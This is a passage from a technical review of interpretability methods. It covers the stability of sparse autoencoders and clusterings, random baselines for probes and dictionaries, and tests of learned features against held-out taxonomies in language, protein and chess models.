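Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026), in *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, varied the amount of training text instead. They compared SAEs trained on activations from 5, 25 and 50 million tokens with one trained on 500 million. For one SAE design on Gemma 2 2B, the share of latents that passed Paulo and Belrose's strict rule rose from 2% to 17% to 29%. Reconstruction at 25 million tokens was already close to that at 500 million, so low reconstruction error is a poor guide to whether another sample would produce the same latents.

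The overlap might be even lower if the runs started from independently chosen weights. In two of the three matched pairs the paper describes, the latents have the same position number in both dictionaries, which would be very unlikely unless the runs began from the same weights. Comparing equally large, separate samples would also help separate the effect of using different text from the effect of using too little.

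Ghosh and colleagues prove that, as the dataset grows, an SAE trained on a fixed fraction of it will come to agree with one trained on all of it. The proof assumes that there is a single best dictionary and that training finds it, so it can't settle whether a model has one correct set of units.

When researchers chose training activations that lay far apart instead of choosing at random, a language model's descriptions of the latents scored higher in 79% of comparisons, but reconstruction was usually worse. Selecting training data by how well people can describe the resulting latents would bring human preferences into the decomposition before anyone chooses its size.

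### Attempts to raise stability

The sparsity rule has a large effect on stability. In GPT-2, Gerasimov and colleagues found that 81% of latents were stable in SAEs with the standard penalty on total activity, compared with 52% in SAEs that used a cap and had about the same number of active latents. The more stable SAEs explained less of the variance (83% compared with 89%).

More stable units aren't necessarily closer to the ones the model uses. In the coloured-shapes example, an SAE with this penalty and room for nine latents would tend, with any seed, to learn the combinations rather than the parts the model uses.

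Other researchers add constraints. Jedryszek and Crook penalised large weights in SAEs for a small Pythia model, which raised the strictly shared portion of live latents from under 2% to about 35%. But about 90% of the latents died (became unusable), with only 1,699 of 16,384 surviving in one setting, so the number of shared latents grew far less than the percentage did. Jedryszek and Crook suspect that the penalty works mostly by selecting a smaller dictionary, but they didn't train an ordinary SAE of that size for comparison. If they are right, the gain in stability comes largely from dividing the representations less finely.

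In *Aligned Training*, Brzozowski and Chung (2026) instead tie each latent's encoder direction to its decoder direction. In tests on two fairly small models, this made dictionaries trained from different seeds more alike and usually improved reconstruction.

The same researchers dispute the best-known remedy, archetypal SAEs, which Thomas Fel and others proposed in 2025. In an archetypal SAE, each latent's direction must be a weighted average of points from a fixed set, usually the centres that k-means finds among the activations, sometimes with a small offset. Fel's team reported more stable dictionaries and credited this constraint. In *Ablating Archetypes*, Brzozowski and Chung (2026) point out that k-means supplied the same centres each time, so all the runs had identical decoder directions before training started.

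To separate the effect of the constraint from that of the shared starting directions, they gave ordinary SAEs the same starting directions. The table shows the average cosine distance between matched latents in two runs, where 0 means their directions are identical.

| Type of SAE | Starting directions | Image model | Language model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Random | 0.433 | 0.200 |
| Archetypal | Same in both runs | 0.243 | 0.170 |
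| Ordinary | Same in both runs | 0.068 | 0.112 |

Using the same starting point alone produced more agreement between runs than the archetypal design did. In a separate test on the language model, the distance between archetypal SAEs with different random starts fell from about 0.88 to 0.35, while the distance between ordinary SAEs fell to 0.17. The archetypal constraint therefore slowed convergence to a common solution.

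This is strong evidence that a shared starting point can explain the reported stability. It comes from pictures of rabbits, one layer of one language model and one set of training settings, so the constraint might still help elsewhere. Brzozowski and Chung also found that activations can share a large average component, which makes unrelated directions look similar. The k-means centres for the language model had an average similarity of 0.36 before they subtracted that component and almost 0 afterwards.

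A shared seed can mislead researchers who don't know about it. Paulo and Belrose learned from Google DeepMind that every SAE in Gemma Scope, a public collection, started from the same seed. They think this probably explains why another team was able to match latents between neighbouring layers.

### Why a stable number of clusters can be wrong

Statisticians also use stability to choose k. In the basic procedure that von Luxburg (2010) sets out in *Clustering stability*, a researcher draws many samples, clusters each one into k groups, and calculates

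instability(k) = average distance between the clusterings of two samples

The researcher then picks the k with the lowest instability. Since instability tends to rise with k even in data without clusters, many versions first divide the instability at each k by its value for structureless data.

Ben-David, von Luxburg and Pál (2006) showed in *A Sober Look at Clustering Stability* that clustering is often stable even when k is wrong, contrary to the intuition that a wrong k forces an arbitrary choice, which will vary between samples. They considered methods that always find the clustering with the best score, such as an ideal version of k-means. With enough data, these methods are stable whenever one clustering is the unique best, whether or not k is right. For example, k-means is stable for every k on points spread evenly along a line, which have no clusters. Symmetry in the data can create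 ties for the best score and make these methods unstable.

Take four tight groups of sentences, equal in size, at positions 0, 2, 10 and 12 on a line. The first two groups are unpleasant, one agitated and one subdued, and the other two are pleasant, one quiet and one lively. Treating each group as a single point gives these results:

| k | Best division | Average squared distance from the centre | Stable? |
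|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | {0, 2} and {10, 12} | 1 | Yes |
| 3 | {0}, {2} and {10, 12}, or {0, 2}, {10} and {12} | 0.5 for both | No |
| 4 | {0}, {2}, {10} and {12} | 0 | Yes |

Two clusters are perfectly stable although there are four groups. The next-best division into two, which separates the group at 0 from the rest, has an average squared distance of 14, so no reasonable sample would produce it. A stability test correctly rules out three clusters, but it can't distinguish between two and four. Even the result for three is fragile, because if the last group moves from 12 to 12.2, splitting the right-hand pair becomes slightly better than splitting the left, and large samples will give the same three clusters every time.

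Von Luxburg, who co-wrote the 2006 paper, later argued that its conclusion is too pessimistic about k-means in practice. The algorithm doesn't always find the best clustering, and its result depends on where its centres start. If k is too large, different starts split different groups, so the results vary. If k is right and the starting centres are well spread, the results tend to agree. If k is too small, they may or may not agree. A stability test can therefore detect too many clusters more reliably than too few. The proof covers only two well-separated groups on a line, but von Luxburg expects the pattern to hold more generally.

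In the example, k-means with two clusters reaches the same answer from any start. With four, poorly chosen starting positions can put two centres in the group at 0 and leave one centre to cover the groups at both 10 and 12, and k-means does not correct this. A stability test that used such starts would rate two clusters as more stable than four.

The argument also holds only when clusters are compact and few, around ten rather than a hundred. It therefore offers little help with the thousand clusters used by Dalvi et al. and Sajjad et al. Ben-David and von Luxburg (2008) add that, without strong assumptions about the data, there is no guaranteed limit on how far the stability measured on a finite sample can be from its true value. Instability is a good reason to doubt a value of k, but a value that passes the test may still be too coarse.

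### What every rerun has in common

Ben-David and colleagues note that a method that ignores the data and always returns the same clustering is perfectly stable. Interpretability methods do use the data, but giving them the same labels and prompts on every run can make them return the same answer. Stability tests catch arbitrary choices, which vary between runs, but miss biases that all runs share.

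Iyer and colleagues, for instance, asked their models to name the emotion in each comment before recording the activations. Rerunning k-means with a hundred new seeds would not show whether that request produced the split between positive and negative. Likewise, the 171 emotion words include so many terms for fear that a cluster of fear words would probably appear however many times the clustering was rerun with the same list.

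To catch a shared bias, researchers have to change its possible source:

- **New prompts.** Ask for the topic of each comment instead of its emotion. If the clusters then follow topic, the first prompt helped to create the emotional ones.
- **New annotators.** Ask people who haven't seen the original categories to sort the same texts into groups of their own. If they produce 12 groups instead of 28, a match with the 28 partly reflects the first list.
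- **New source texts.** When van der Ben and colleagues used emotion stories from two models, the arousal result varied with the stories, which new seeds could not have revealed.
- **Another clustering method.** Choose one with different assumptions. Merging the groups whose union adds least to the spread favours compact clusters, just as k-means does, so agreement between the two is weak evidence. Single linkage, which joins groups through their closest members, can follow long, thin shapes and is a tougher check.

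New annotators can share a bias with the old ones. English speakers who sort comments about feelings will probably all have a group for anger, and the models learned from text by people who use the same word. Agreement among several sets of annotators would show that the category doesn't depend on one team's list, but the category could still come from the vocabulary of the comments.

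## Random baselines

Changing the prompt or the annotators tests for one shared bias at a time. A random baseline is a broader test, which estimates how well the same procedure would match human categories if the model had not learned them. The researcher replaces one part of the procedure with a random version, leaves the rest unchanged and compares the scores. If the random version scores nearly as well, the original part contributed little to the match.

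| What the researcher randomises | What stays the same | What the comparison tests |
|---|---|---|
| The network's weights | The texts, the method and the scoring | Whether the match depends on anything the model learned |
| The dictionary's directions | The trained network and the texts | Whether it depends on the directions the SAE learned |
| A probe's labels | The activations and the type of probe | Whether the probe could have learned any labels equally well |
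| Which items belong to which category | The decomposition, and the sizes and nesting of the categories | Whether it depends on these categories or would arise with any of the same shape |

One random run isn't enough, because random scores vary. *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt* (2026) compared a baseline using random labels with one using random directions, and found that they differed more in their spread than in their averages. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* recommends repeating the random version B times and calculating

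p = (1 + number of random runs that score at least as high as the real one) / (B + 1)

With 100 random runs, the smallest possible p-value is 1/101, or about 0.01. The paper's title refers to a 2009 experiment in which a standard brain-scan analysis found activity related to social emotions in a dead fish.

### Random network weights

The same paper applied this test to BERT. Linear probes predicted the sentiment of film reviews from activations averaged over each text. They did better than chance at every layer, but they did not do significantly better at any layer than probes on 100 copies of BERT with random weights. A random network still turns each word into a consistent list of numbers, so the average partly reflects which words a review contains, and words like "awful" indicate its sentiment.

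For parts of speech, only BERT's middle layers beat the random copies. The other layers may still contain the information, because much of it is already present in the tokens and survives random layers. Comparing with the baseline therefore measures how much the trained model adds.

Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) ran the comparison for SAEs in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*. They randomised the weights of Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters in three ways: keeping the trained token embeddings, randomising the embeddings too, or restoring the weights from before training. They also included a control that kept the trained weights but gave each occurrence of a token a new random embedding.

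For 100 latents from each SAE, a language model wrote an explanation of what the latent responds to, then used it to judge whether marked tokens in new examples activated the latent. The team scored these judgements on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. In the largest model, the score curves for the trained and randomised networks overlapped, while the control stayed near 0.5. The gap between the two networks was larger in the smallest model.

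The control had all the trained weights but scored near chance, while untrained networks scored well. The explanation score therefore depends heavily on whether each word enters the network in a consistent form, and is weak evidence of what the network learned.

Heap and colleagues offer a possible explanation. Suppose each input x is a sum of a few directions, x = D·z, where z lists their strengths and is mostly zeros. A layer with random weights W turns this into

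W·x = (W·D)·z

Only the directions have changed, so an SAE can still find the same sparse pattern in the strengths. Text has structure of its own, and a random network passes it on. In another experiment, passing word embeddings through a small random network even made them look sparser. Heap and colleagues leave open which of these two effects matters more in full-sized models.

People who replied to the paper mostly accepted the result but disputed its importance. A commenter in the forum thread *Can somebody ELI5 how much I should update on the recent SAE* pointed out that SAEs trained on random networks still have latents that respond to a single token, and that these are the easiest to explain. Heap and colleagues' examples fit this, including a latent from a randomised network that responded to "Christian" both in the name Hans Christian Andersen and in a phrase about Christian leaders.

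The thread also quotes an earlier check from *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023). They trained an SAE on a one-layer model with random weights, found many single-token latents, and could not make much sense of the rest. They concluded that training gives activations a richer structure than the text alone does.

Heap and colleagues' own data support this reply. They measured how widely each latent's activity spread across different tokens. In trained networks, the spread grew in later layers, and some latents that responded to many different tokens were still easy to explain. The spread stayed low in the random networks. A better baseline would therefore compare only latents that respond to several tokens. *Single-Token Features as Extreme Monosemanticity* examined 3.5 million latents in five models and found that single-token latents are concentrated in the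 first layer, so this restriction matters most near the input.

Random weights are also a harder baseline to beat for some categories than for others. A random network can preserve a category that depends on which words are present, such as whether a review is cheerful. It should do worse on one the model has to compute, such as where a knight stands after thirty moves. As Heap and colleagues note, the earlier study of chess models found that SAEs extracted much more meaningful structure from trained networks than from random ones.

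### Random dictionary directions

Even if the network has learned something, the SAE may not have. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, tested this by keeping the trained network and restricting what the SAE could learn. They compared ordinary SAEs with three restricted kinds:

- A frozen decoder keeps its random starting directions, while the encoder learns when each latent should be active.
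- A soft-frozen decoder can adjust its directions, but each must keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random start.
- A frozen encoder keeps random weights for deciding when latents are active, while the decoder and the activation thresholds are learned.

Two of their tests are sparse probing and causal editing. Sparse probing picks the one latent that best separates texts with and without a concept, and measures how accurately it classifies new texts, where guessing scores 0.50. Causal editing changes latents to alter one fact in the model's output while preserving others, for example to place Paris in Japan but keep French as the language Parisians speak. The score averages success at both.

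In their summary, Korznikov and colleagues compare the best baseline on each test with trained SAEs. The baseline scores 0.87 against the SAEs' 0.90 on interpretability, 0.69 against 0.72 on sparse probing, and 0.73 against 0.72 on causal editing. The table gives the results separately for one SAE design on Gemma 2 2B.

| SAE | Variance explained | Sparse probing | Causal editing |
|---|---|---|---|
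| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.55 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.64 |

No single baseline matches the trained SAE on everything. An edit that changed nothing would score about 0.5 on causal editing, because it would fail completely at one half of the task and succeed completely at the other, so the frozen decoder's 0.55 is a poor result. In a later layer of the same model, every SAE, including the trained one, scored between 0.49 and 0.51, which is too close to tell them apart.

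The soft-frozen decoder, which did best on editing, is only partly random. Its directions can move during training until their similarity to their starting points falls to 0.8. A direction at that limit can have a similarity of 0.6 to some other, useful direction, since 0.8² + 0.6² = 1, whereas two random directions in this model's 2,304 dimensions typically have a similarity of about 0.02. Korznikov and colleagues also tried a stricter limit of 0.95, which allows a similarity of only about 0.31. Causal editing scores fell from 0.73 to 0.68 and sparse probing scores from 0.66 to 0.64, so the high scores don't depend entirely on the looser limit.

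With three runs of each SAE, the trained SAEs did significantly better in 21 of 30 comparisons on sparse probing and 20 of 30 on causal editing. Training usually helps, but by much less than one would expect from the raw scores. On sparse probing, the frozen decoder achieved 87% of the trained SAE's advantage over guessing. With 73,728 latents to choose from, some will fit almost any concept. A researcher matching latents to a taxonomy could use a random dictionary of the same size to see how good the best match would be without training.

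The team also generated artificial activations from 3,200 known features to check whether an SAE that reconstructs activations well has found the right features. When some features were much more common than others, as in real text, all four SAE designs explained about 71% of the variance. TopK recovered 43% of the features, while the other three designs recovered only 7–9%, nearly all of them among the most common. When every feature was equally common, TopK recovered 99.9% of them and another design recovered three of the 3,200.

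This test was unusually hard in that an average of 20 features were active in only 100 dimensions, which is much more crowded than 160 latents in Gemma's 2,304. The percentages may therefore not carry over to real models. But a researcher who saw only the reconstruction scores could not have told a design that found 43% of the features from one that found 7%.

Random dictionaries also help check stability. *Null-Calibrated Evaluation of Sparse Autoencoder Decoder Reproducibility* compares the similarity between SAEs trained from different seeds with the similarity between random dictionaries. In some runs with limited computing power, reconstruction seemed to have stopped improving while the similarity between SAEs was within 1.5% of that between random dictionaries.

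### Random labels for a probe

Probes need a different baseline because they learn from labels, and a flexible probe could learn almost any labels. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed giving the probe a second, meaningless task. For parts of speech, the researcher assigns each word in the vocabulary a random tag and uses it wherever the word appears. "Walk" might be a preposition in every sentence. A probe can learn this only by memorising words, so

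selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task

Hewitt and Liang found that popular probes on ELMo, an early language model, were not selective. Probes on the first layer were slightly more accurate at tagging parts of speech than probes on the second, but the second-layer probes were substantially more selective.

The details of the control determine what it tests. *Knowing Before Answering* (2026) shuffled the labels of individual examples in a task with three categories. Accuracy fell from between 0.69 and 0.91, depending on the model, to about 0.33, which is chance level. A probe can hardly do better on new examples whose labels are random. This control can reveal leaks between the training and test data, but it doesn't test whether the probe memorises words.

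Critics also object to Hewitt and Liang's version. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) points out that "love" can be a noun or a verb in real text but has only one tag in the control task, so the task is unlike language and fairly easy. In *Probing via Prompting* (2022), a probe scored 74% on random tags, only 20 points below its score on real ones. This made it the worst probe in the study by selectivity, although another test had suggested the opposite. Activations contain information about which word they came from, so success on random tags may not come from the probe alone.

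Selectivity can even be negative. *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss* (2026) found this for the distance between grammatically linked words, which depends more on the sentence than on the word. Memorising a random value for each word was easier than predicting the real distance. Low or negative selectivity therefore does not prove that the model lacks a category.

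A good control preserves any pattern that would let a probe score well without detecting the category. In *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026), success rates differed between positions in the model's reasoning, so a probe might have predicted success from position alone. The researchers shuffled labels only among activations at the same position, which left each position's success rate unchanged. All 50 probes in the main results beat their controls, by an average of 0.28 for a Llama model and 0.26 for a Qwen model.

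A random-label baseline can't show whether a probe relies on a cue that usually accompanies the category, because shuffling the labels also breaks their link with the cue. Lysnæs-Larsen, Eggen and Strümke (2025), in *Probing the Probes*, showed how strong such cues can be in an image model. They trained a probe to detect horses, collected horseless pictures that it wrongly flagged, and trained a second probe to tell those from other horseless pictures. Across 148 concepts, these second probes were trained without any examples of the concept but still identified it 74% of the time, compared with 81% for ordinary probes and 50% for guessing.

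### Trying to falsify "reasoning" latents

Reasoning has obvious cues of this kind. Researchers often look for reasoning latents by keeping those that are more active on worked solutions than on ordinary text, but worked solutions also contain many phrases like "wait" and "let's break this down". Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?*, a paper at the machine learning conference ICML, tested whether such latents respond to reasoning or to its usual wording. They examined 22 combinations of model, layer and dataset, in three stages:

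1. They kept the 100 latents whose activity differed most between reasoning and ordinary web text.
2. They inserted a few of each latent's most activating tokens into ordinary text and checked whether its activity rose.
3. For up to 20 of the remaining latents per combination, Gemini 3 Pro guessed what the latent detects. It then wrote text without reasoning that should activate the latent, and paraphrases of reasoning that should not.

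Inserting tokens activated between 45% and 90% of the latents, depending on the combination. This range includes small effects, and the team classified each latent by its strongest result from several ways of inserting tokens, which makes finding an effect more likely. In the 14 combinations that the main results cover, 23% to 66% of latents showed large effects. Even these lower figures make a latent's preference for worked solutions weak evidence that it represents reasoning.

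None of the 248 latents that reached the third stage met the team's criteria for a genuine reasoning latent. Many responded to openings such as "I need to figure out" or to formal phrases such as "We are given". But Gemini had up to ten rounds to find counterexamples for each latent, and a search that persistent might disqualify almost any latent. Interpreting the result would require knowing how many latents for an undisputed concept, such as Python code, would pass the same test.

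The steering results add little evidence. Strengthening three of the latents never improved scores on two difficult exams, and one of them cut the score on a science exam from 37.9% to 13.6%. The team added each direction at twice the latent's highest recorded activity, which could disrupt a model regardless of what the latent represents.

Ma and colleagues also explain why SAEs might favour wording. Suppose reasoning text activates one cue direction at strength 1, while the reasoning itself has the same overall magnitude but is spread over 100 directions at about 0.1 each. The usual sparsity penalty reduces every strength by a fixed amount and sets anything smaller to zero. If that amount is 0.3, the cue survives at 0.7 and the reasoning almost disappears. They accept that information about reasoning may therefore be spread over many latents, or mixed with cues in single ones. Their results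 are evidence against labelling individual latents "reasoning", but the models may still represent reasoning in some other form.

### Scrambling the taxonomy

For a claim about human categories, the most direct baseline is a false taxonomy of the same shape. Suppose a researcher has 240 sentences, 20 for each of the twelve feelings, and a psychologist's list that sorts the feelings into four kinds of three. The researcher clusters the activations at every k from 2 to 12 and reports the best agreement with the four kinds, an adjusted mutual information of 0.44 at k = 5. These numbers and the results below are invented. The test has four steps:

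1. Shuffle the feelings among the four kinds, three to each, keeping every feeling's 20 sentences together. One scramble might put fury with calm and pride.
2. Score the existing clusterings against the scrambled kinds at every k from 2 to 12, and keep the highest score.
3. Repeat this for 1,000 scrambles.
4. Count how many score at least 0.44 and calculate p with the formula above.

Step 2 repeats the researcher's own search. The table shows what happens with and without it.

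| How the scrambles are scored | Average score | Scrambles scoring at least 0.44 | p |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always at k = 5 | 0.22 | 11 of 1,000 | 0.012 |
| At the best k for each scramble | 0.38 | 93 of 1,000 | 0.094 |

The match is weak evidence that the activations follow the psychologist's four kinds. The comparison in the first row makes the match look more convincing than it is, because the researcher picked k = 5 to suit the real kinds. When every false taxonomy gets the same advantage, as in the second row, about one in eleven does as well as the psychologist's.

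The search raises the scores of false taxonomies so much because fine clusters fit many groupings. If each of twelve clusters held exactly one feeling, the adjusted score would be about 0.71 for the real kinds and for every scramble. If the researcher also selected the layer or prompt by its agreement with the list, the researcher has to repeat that selection for each scramble.

The researcher should shuffle at the level that matches the claim. Shuffling single sentences among the feelings would bring the average score close to zero, so almost any clustering related to feelings would beat it. Beating that baseline would support the claim that the clusters are related to feelings, but not that they follow these four kinds.

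Even with a p-value of 0.001, shared vocabulary could still explain the match. To test this, the researcher can run the same scrambles on averaged static word embeddings of the sentences. If the real kinds match these embeddings better than the scrambles do, and just as clearly as before, the words alone are enough to produce the match.

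## Held-out taxonomies and tests outside the label set

Scrambling a taxonomy shows how well false categories would do in the same search, but the real categories still guided the choice of every setting. A stricter test compares the decomposition with something that played no part in choosing it. For example, a researcher could pick the number of clusters using one list of feelings, then check the clusters against a quite different list, which they could easily fail to match.

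### Three degrees of independence

A test can be more or less independent of the choice that came before it. For the twelve feelings, a researcher could hold back any of the following:

- Withheld categories come from the same taxonomy. The researcher chooses k using eight of the feelings, then tests the clusters on the other four. This catches a k that suits only those eight. But whoever wrote the list probably divided all twelve feelings about equally finely, so the test reveals little about the level of detail.
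- A rival taxonomy divides the same domain differently. One list might sort feelings by how pleasant and intense they are, and another by whether they make people approach, withdraw or stay put.
- Unnamed consequences are predictions that need nobody's categories. For example, the model should continue two sentences from the same cluster in more similar ways than two sentences from different clusters.

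Testing the same categories on new sentences is weaker than any of these, because it only rules out a lucky sample. The three hierarchies Peng and colleagues used were more independent, since they had no role in training the SAEs.

### Choosing with one taxonomy and testing on another

Call the taxonomy that guides the choice A, and the held-out one B. The test then has six steps:

1. Before looking at any activations, write down A, B and the score on B that would count as a failure.
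2. Use A to choose everything adjustable, including the prompt, the layer, the method and the number of units.
3. Freeze these choices, along with the rule for counting a match.
4. Score the frozen decomposition on B, using new texts that carry both sets of labels.
5. Score it on many scrambled versions of B.
6. Report all the scores. If the result prompts any change to the decomposition, B has become part of the choice, and the next test needs a third taxonomy.

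Step 5 needs care when A and B overlap. Let A be the psychologist's four kinds of feeling: pleasant and lively, pleasant and quiet, unpleasant and agitated, unpleasant and subdued. Let B sort the same feelings by what they make people do:

- approach: delight, excitement, pride, fury
- withdraw: terror, disgust, sadness, loneliness
- stay put: calm, relief, contentment, boredom

Knowing a feeling's kind in A removes 1.13 of the 1.58 bits of uncertainty about its category in B, even though the lists look different. Clusters that copied A exactly would therefore agree well with B, and more closely than with most scrambled versions of B, but they would not have passed a new test.

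Shuffling feelings only within each of A's four kinds fixes this, because every scramble then overlaps with A as much as B does. Clusters that merely copied A would score the same on B as on the scrambles. In this example only nine arrangements are possible, including B itself, so even a perfect result would occur by luck one time in nine. A real test would need more than twelve feelings.

Scrambling can't correct for a common origin. B may be partly based on A, and even if it isn't, the categories in both lists and in the model may come from the same everyday vocabulary, as can happen with new annotators. Success on B therefore shows only that the decomposition wasn't tuned to the quirks of A.

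### The same network under two sets of labels

Step 4 uses texts with both sets of labels because changing the data can by itself change the result. In *Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations*, Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues (2022) studied one network that sorts photographs into 365 kinds of scene. They described it twice, once with each of two collections of photographs in which people had labelled the objects.

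They first labelled 123 of the network's neurons with the object each responded to best. For 60 of them, the labels from the two collections were very different. One neuron was labelled "pool table" using one collection and "horse" using the other. The neurons' scores for the other collection's label were usually below the standard threshold for a response, which suggests that most of these neurons did not respond to both objects.

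The team also trained two directions, one from each collection of photographs, for each of 32 fairly common objects. The directions detected their objects well, but the two directions for the same object had an average cosine similarity below 0.1. Both collections used the same words as labels, so the photographs must account for much of the difference. Dogs, for example, appeared in 12% of one collection and 0.5% of the other.

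Different directions can sometimes separate the same categories, so low similarity doesn't prove that either direction would fail on the other photographs. It does mean that a researcher who tests taxonomy A on one set of texts and taxonomy B on another can't tell whether a poor score on B comes from its categories or its texts. Ramaswamy and colleagues recommend labelled data that resemble the network's training data, but they note that researchers have mostly used whichever datasets already had labels. The available taxonomies therefore also determine which inputs a network is tested on.

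### Categories derived from data

Neuroscientists have compared categories derived from data with categories written by experts, scoring both on held-out results. Beam, Potts and colleagues (2021), in *A data-driven framework for mapping domains of human neurobiology*, collected 18,155 brain-scanning articles. They recorded which of 1,683 terms for mental functions each article used and which of 118 brain structures it reported as active. For every k from 2 to 50, they then used k-means to group structures that tended to appear with the same terms. Each group of structures, together with its most characteristic terms, became a domain such as memory or reward.

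They built the domains from 70% of the articles, adjusted settings on another 20%, and kept the last 10% for testing. They compared the domains with the Research Domain Criteria (RDoC), an expert framework of basic brain systems, and the *Diagnostic and Statistical Manual* (DSM), which psychiatrists use for diagnosis.

One test used the terms in an article to predict which structures it reported. A score of 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The data-derived domains scored 0.020 to 0.049 higher than RDoC and 0.055 to 0.091 higher than the DSM. The expert frameworks had one advantage, because the team used all the articles, including the test articles, to assign structures to the expert categories. They also had a disadvantage, because the team chose the number of terms in each data-derived domain to maximise this kind of prediction but chose the experts' terms by similarity of meaning.

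The study's 1,683 terms came from public lists, including RDoC, so the terms and the experts' categories have a common origin. The method could regroup the experts' words but could not add to them. When Beam and colleagues repeated the procedure using only the terms, the domains resembled both expert frameworks more closely. The brain data therefore weakened the words' pull towards the experts' categories.

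The study also shows why a held-out test may not settle the number of categories. On all three of the team's measures, the domains did better than chance for every number of domains tested. Memory and emotion share a domain when there are six but separate when there are eight. The team used six partly because a small number is easier to interpret, and they state that no set of domains is optimal. The ranking of the three frameworks stayed the same when they used nine domains, the number in the DSM. The result supports deriving categories from data, but it doesn't favor six in particular.

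A more independent design uses brain scans instead of the words in articles. In *A data-driven latent variable approach to validating the research domain criteria framework*, Quah, Jo and colleagues took 84 brain activation maps from 19 studies, fitted their models to 37 and held out the rest. This design doesn't need a word list, although they chose the 37 maps to balance RDoC's domains.

### When a unit disagrees with the database

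If researchers choose a decomposition because it agrees with a taxonomy, its disagreements with that taxonomy can be more informative than its matches. Simon and Zou (2024), in *InterPLM*, found such disagreements in a protein language model, which reads sequences of amino acids. They trained SAEs with 10,240 latents on each of the model's six layers and compared the latents with Swiss-Prot, a curated database that marks the parts of proteins with known functions. In one layer, 2,548 latents matched a Swiss-Prot category.

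The researchers had also used Swiss-Prot to choose the SAEs. They trained 20 per layer and kept the one whose best latents agreed most closely with the database. They counted matches on new proteins, but the categories were largely the same. Selection can't explain the whole result, because they chose SAEs in a similar way for a copy of the model with shuffled weights, and none of those SAEs' latents matched a Swiss-Prot category, although hundreds responded to single types of amino acid.

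The scoring also makes the number of matches a poor guide to granularity. One latent was active on two amino acids in each example of a region hundreds of amino acids long. It never activated outside the region, but it covered only 1.1% of it, so its F1 by the usual formula is about 0.02. Simon and Zou instead gave full credit for finding any part of a region, which raised the score to 1. This is reasonable for finding latents related to a category, but it counts latents far narrower than Swiss-Prot's categories as matches.

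The disagreements came from proteins where a latent was active but Swiss-Prot had no label. One latent responds to a short pattern called a Nudix box. All but one of the proteins that strongly activated it had the Nudix label in Swiss-Prot. The researchers looked up the exception in another database, InterPro, which listed a Nudix motif for it. Although Swiss-Prot had shaped the choice of SAE, the latent can't simply be reproducing Swiss-Prot's labels, because it was also active on a motif that Swiss-Prot had missed.

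This is good evidence that the latent tracks the motif and not the quirks of one database's labelling. But both databases have a "Nudix box" category, so the latent found a missing example of a known category, not a new one. Simon and Zou describe a few such cases, but only a random sample of apparent errors would show how many of them are really missing labels.

In *Towards functional annotation with latent protein language model features*, Silberg, Simon and Zou (2025) extended the search to more than 20 sources of annotations and identified at least 491 labels missing from CATH, a classification of protein structures. They also tested latents on unannotated proteins from environmental samples. For 615 of 10,240 latents, the protein regions that activated the latent had consistently similar three-dimensional shapes. This comparison uses no labels, so it tests whether a latent picks out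 something real even if no database has named it.

Laboratory measurements are even further from the labels. *Deep mutational scanning* experiments change a protein's amino acids and measure how well each variant works. *Decoding Loss-of-Function Variants with Sparse Concept Features of ESM-2* reports that variants lost more function when they silenced a latent at more positions along the protein, although the SAEs were not trained on data from these experiments. The latents in this study all matched known annotations. Crediting the annotations for the result would require showing that latents without any annotation predict damage less well.

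### Chess concepts outside human play

Any language model may have picked up its categories from the people who wrote its training text. AlphaZero, a Google DeepMind program, doesn't have this problem because it learned chess only by playing against itself. McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2022), in *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero*, still found many close matches between its activations and human chess concepts. Those matches can't come from human writing, but they may come from the rules of chess, which people and AlphaZero share.

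That study started from human concepts. Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, searched the same program for concepts that people lack. When AlphaZero considers a position, it explores many possible continuations and prefers one. The researchers looked for the sparsest direction v that satisfies

v · z⁺ ≥ v · z⁻

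at every step, where z⁺ is the activation along the preferred continuation and z⁻ is the activation along a worse one. This condition requires no labels. It produces many directions, so they applied two filters:

- A direction had to be teachable. They trained an earlier, weaker version of AlphaZero on positions that illustrate the direction and checked whether it then chose better moves in other such positions. This stage removed 97.6% of the candidates.
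- It had to be new. They kept a direction only if they could rebuild it more accurately from the main directions in AlphaZero's games than from those in grandmasters' games. This removed 27.1% of the rest.

The second filter is less strict than it sounds because the candidates came from AlphaZero's own play, which probably gives the directions in its games an advantage. Grandmasters' games are also only a sample of how people play, and don't cover everything people know about chess.

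The final test involved four grandmasters, all current or former world champions. Each solved puzzles that illustrated three or four concepts, studied AlphaZero's solutions, then tried new puzzles for the same concepts. Nobody told them what the concepts were. Together they found AlphaZero's move in 13 of 52 puzzles before studying and 24 of 51 afterwards. Results improved for eight of the 13 concepts, stayed the same for three and got worse for two.

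In one puzzle, a grandmaster moved a bishop to a natural central square. AlphaZero first moved it further forward, which provoked a pawn move that weakened the opponent's king, and then brought it back to the square the grandmaster had chosen. The weakness made a later queen sacrifice work. The grandmaster solved none of the four puzzles for this concept before studying the solutions, and two of four afterwards.

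Success here means agreeing with AlphaZero's moves, so the test doesn't depend on any list of concepts. But the study had no control group of grandmasters. Studying AlphaZero's solutions to unrelated puzzles might have helped the players as much, by prompting them to look for strange moves. Schut and colleagues raise this possibility but think such experienced players are less susceptible to it. They did have a control for the weaker program, which improved much less when trained on random positions from AlphaZero's games. However, training on one concept's positions also helped it more with random positions, so part of the benefit was general.

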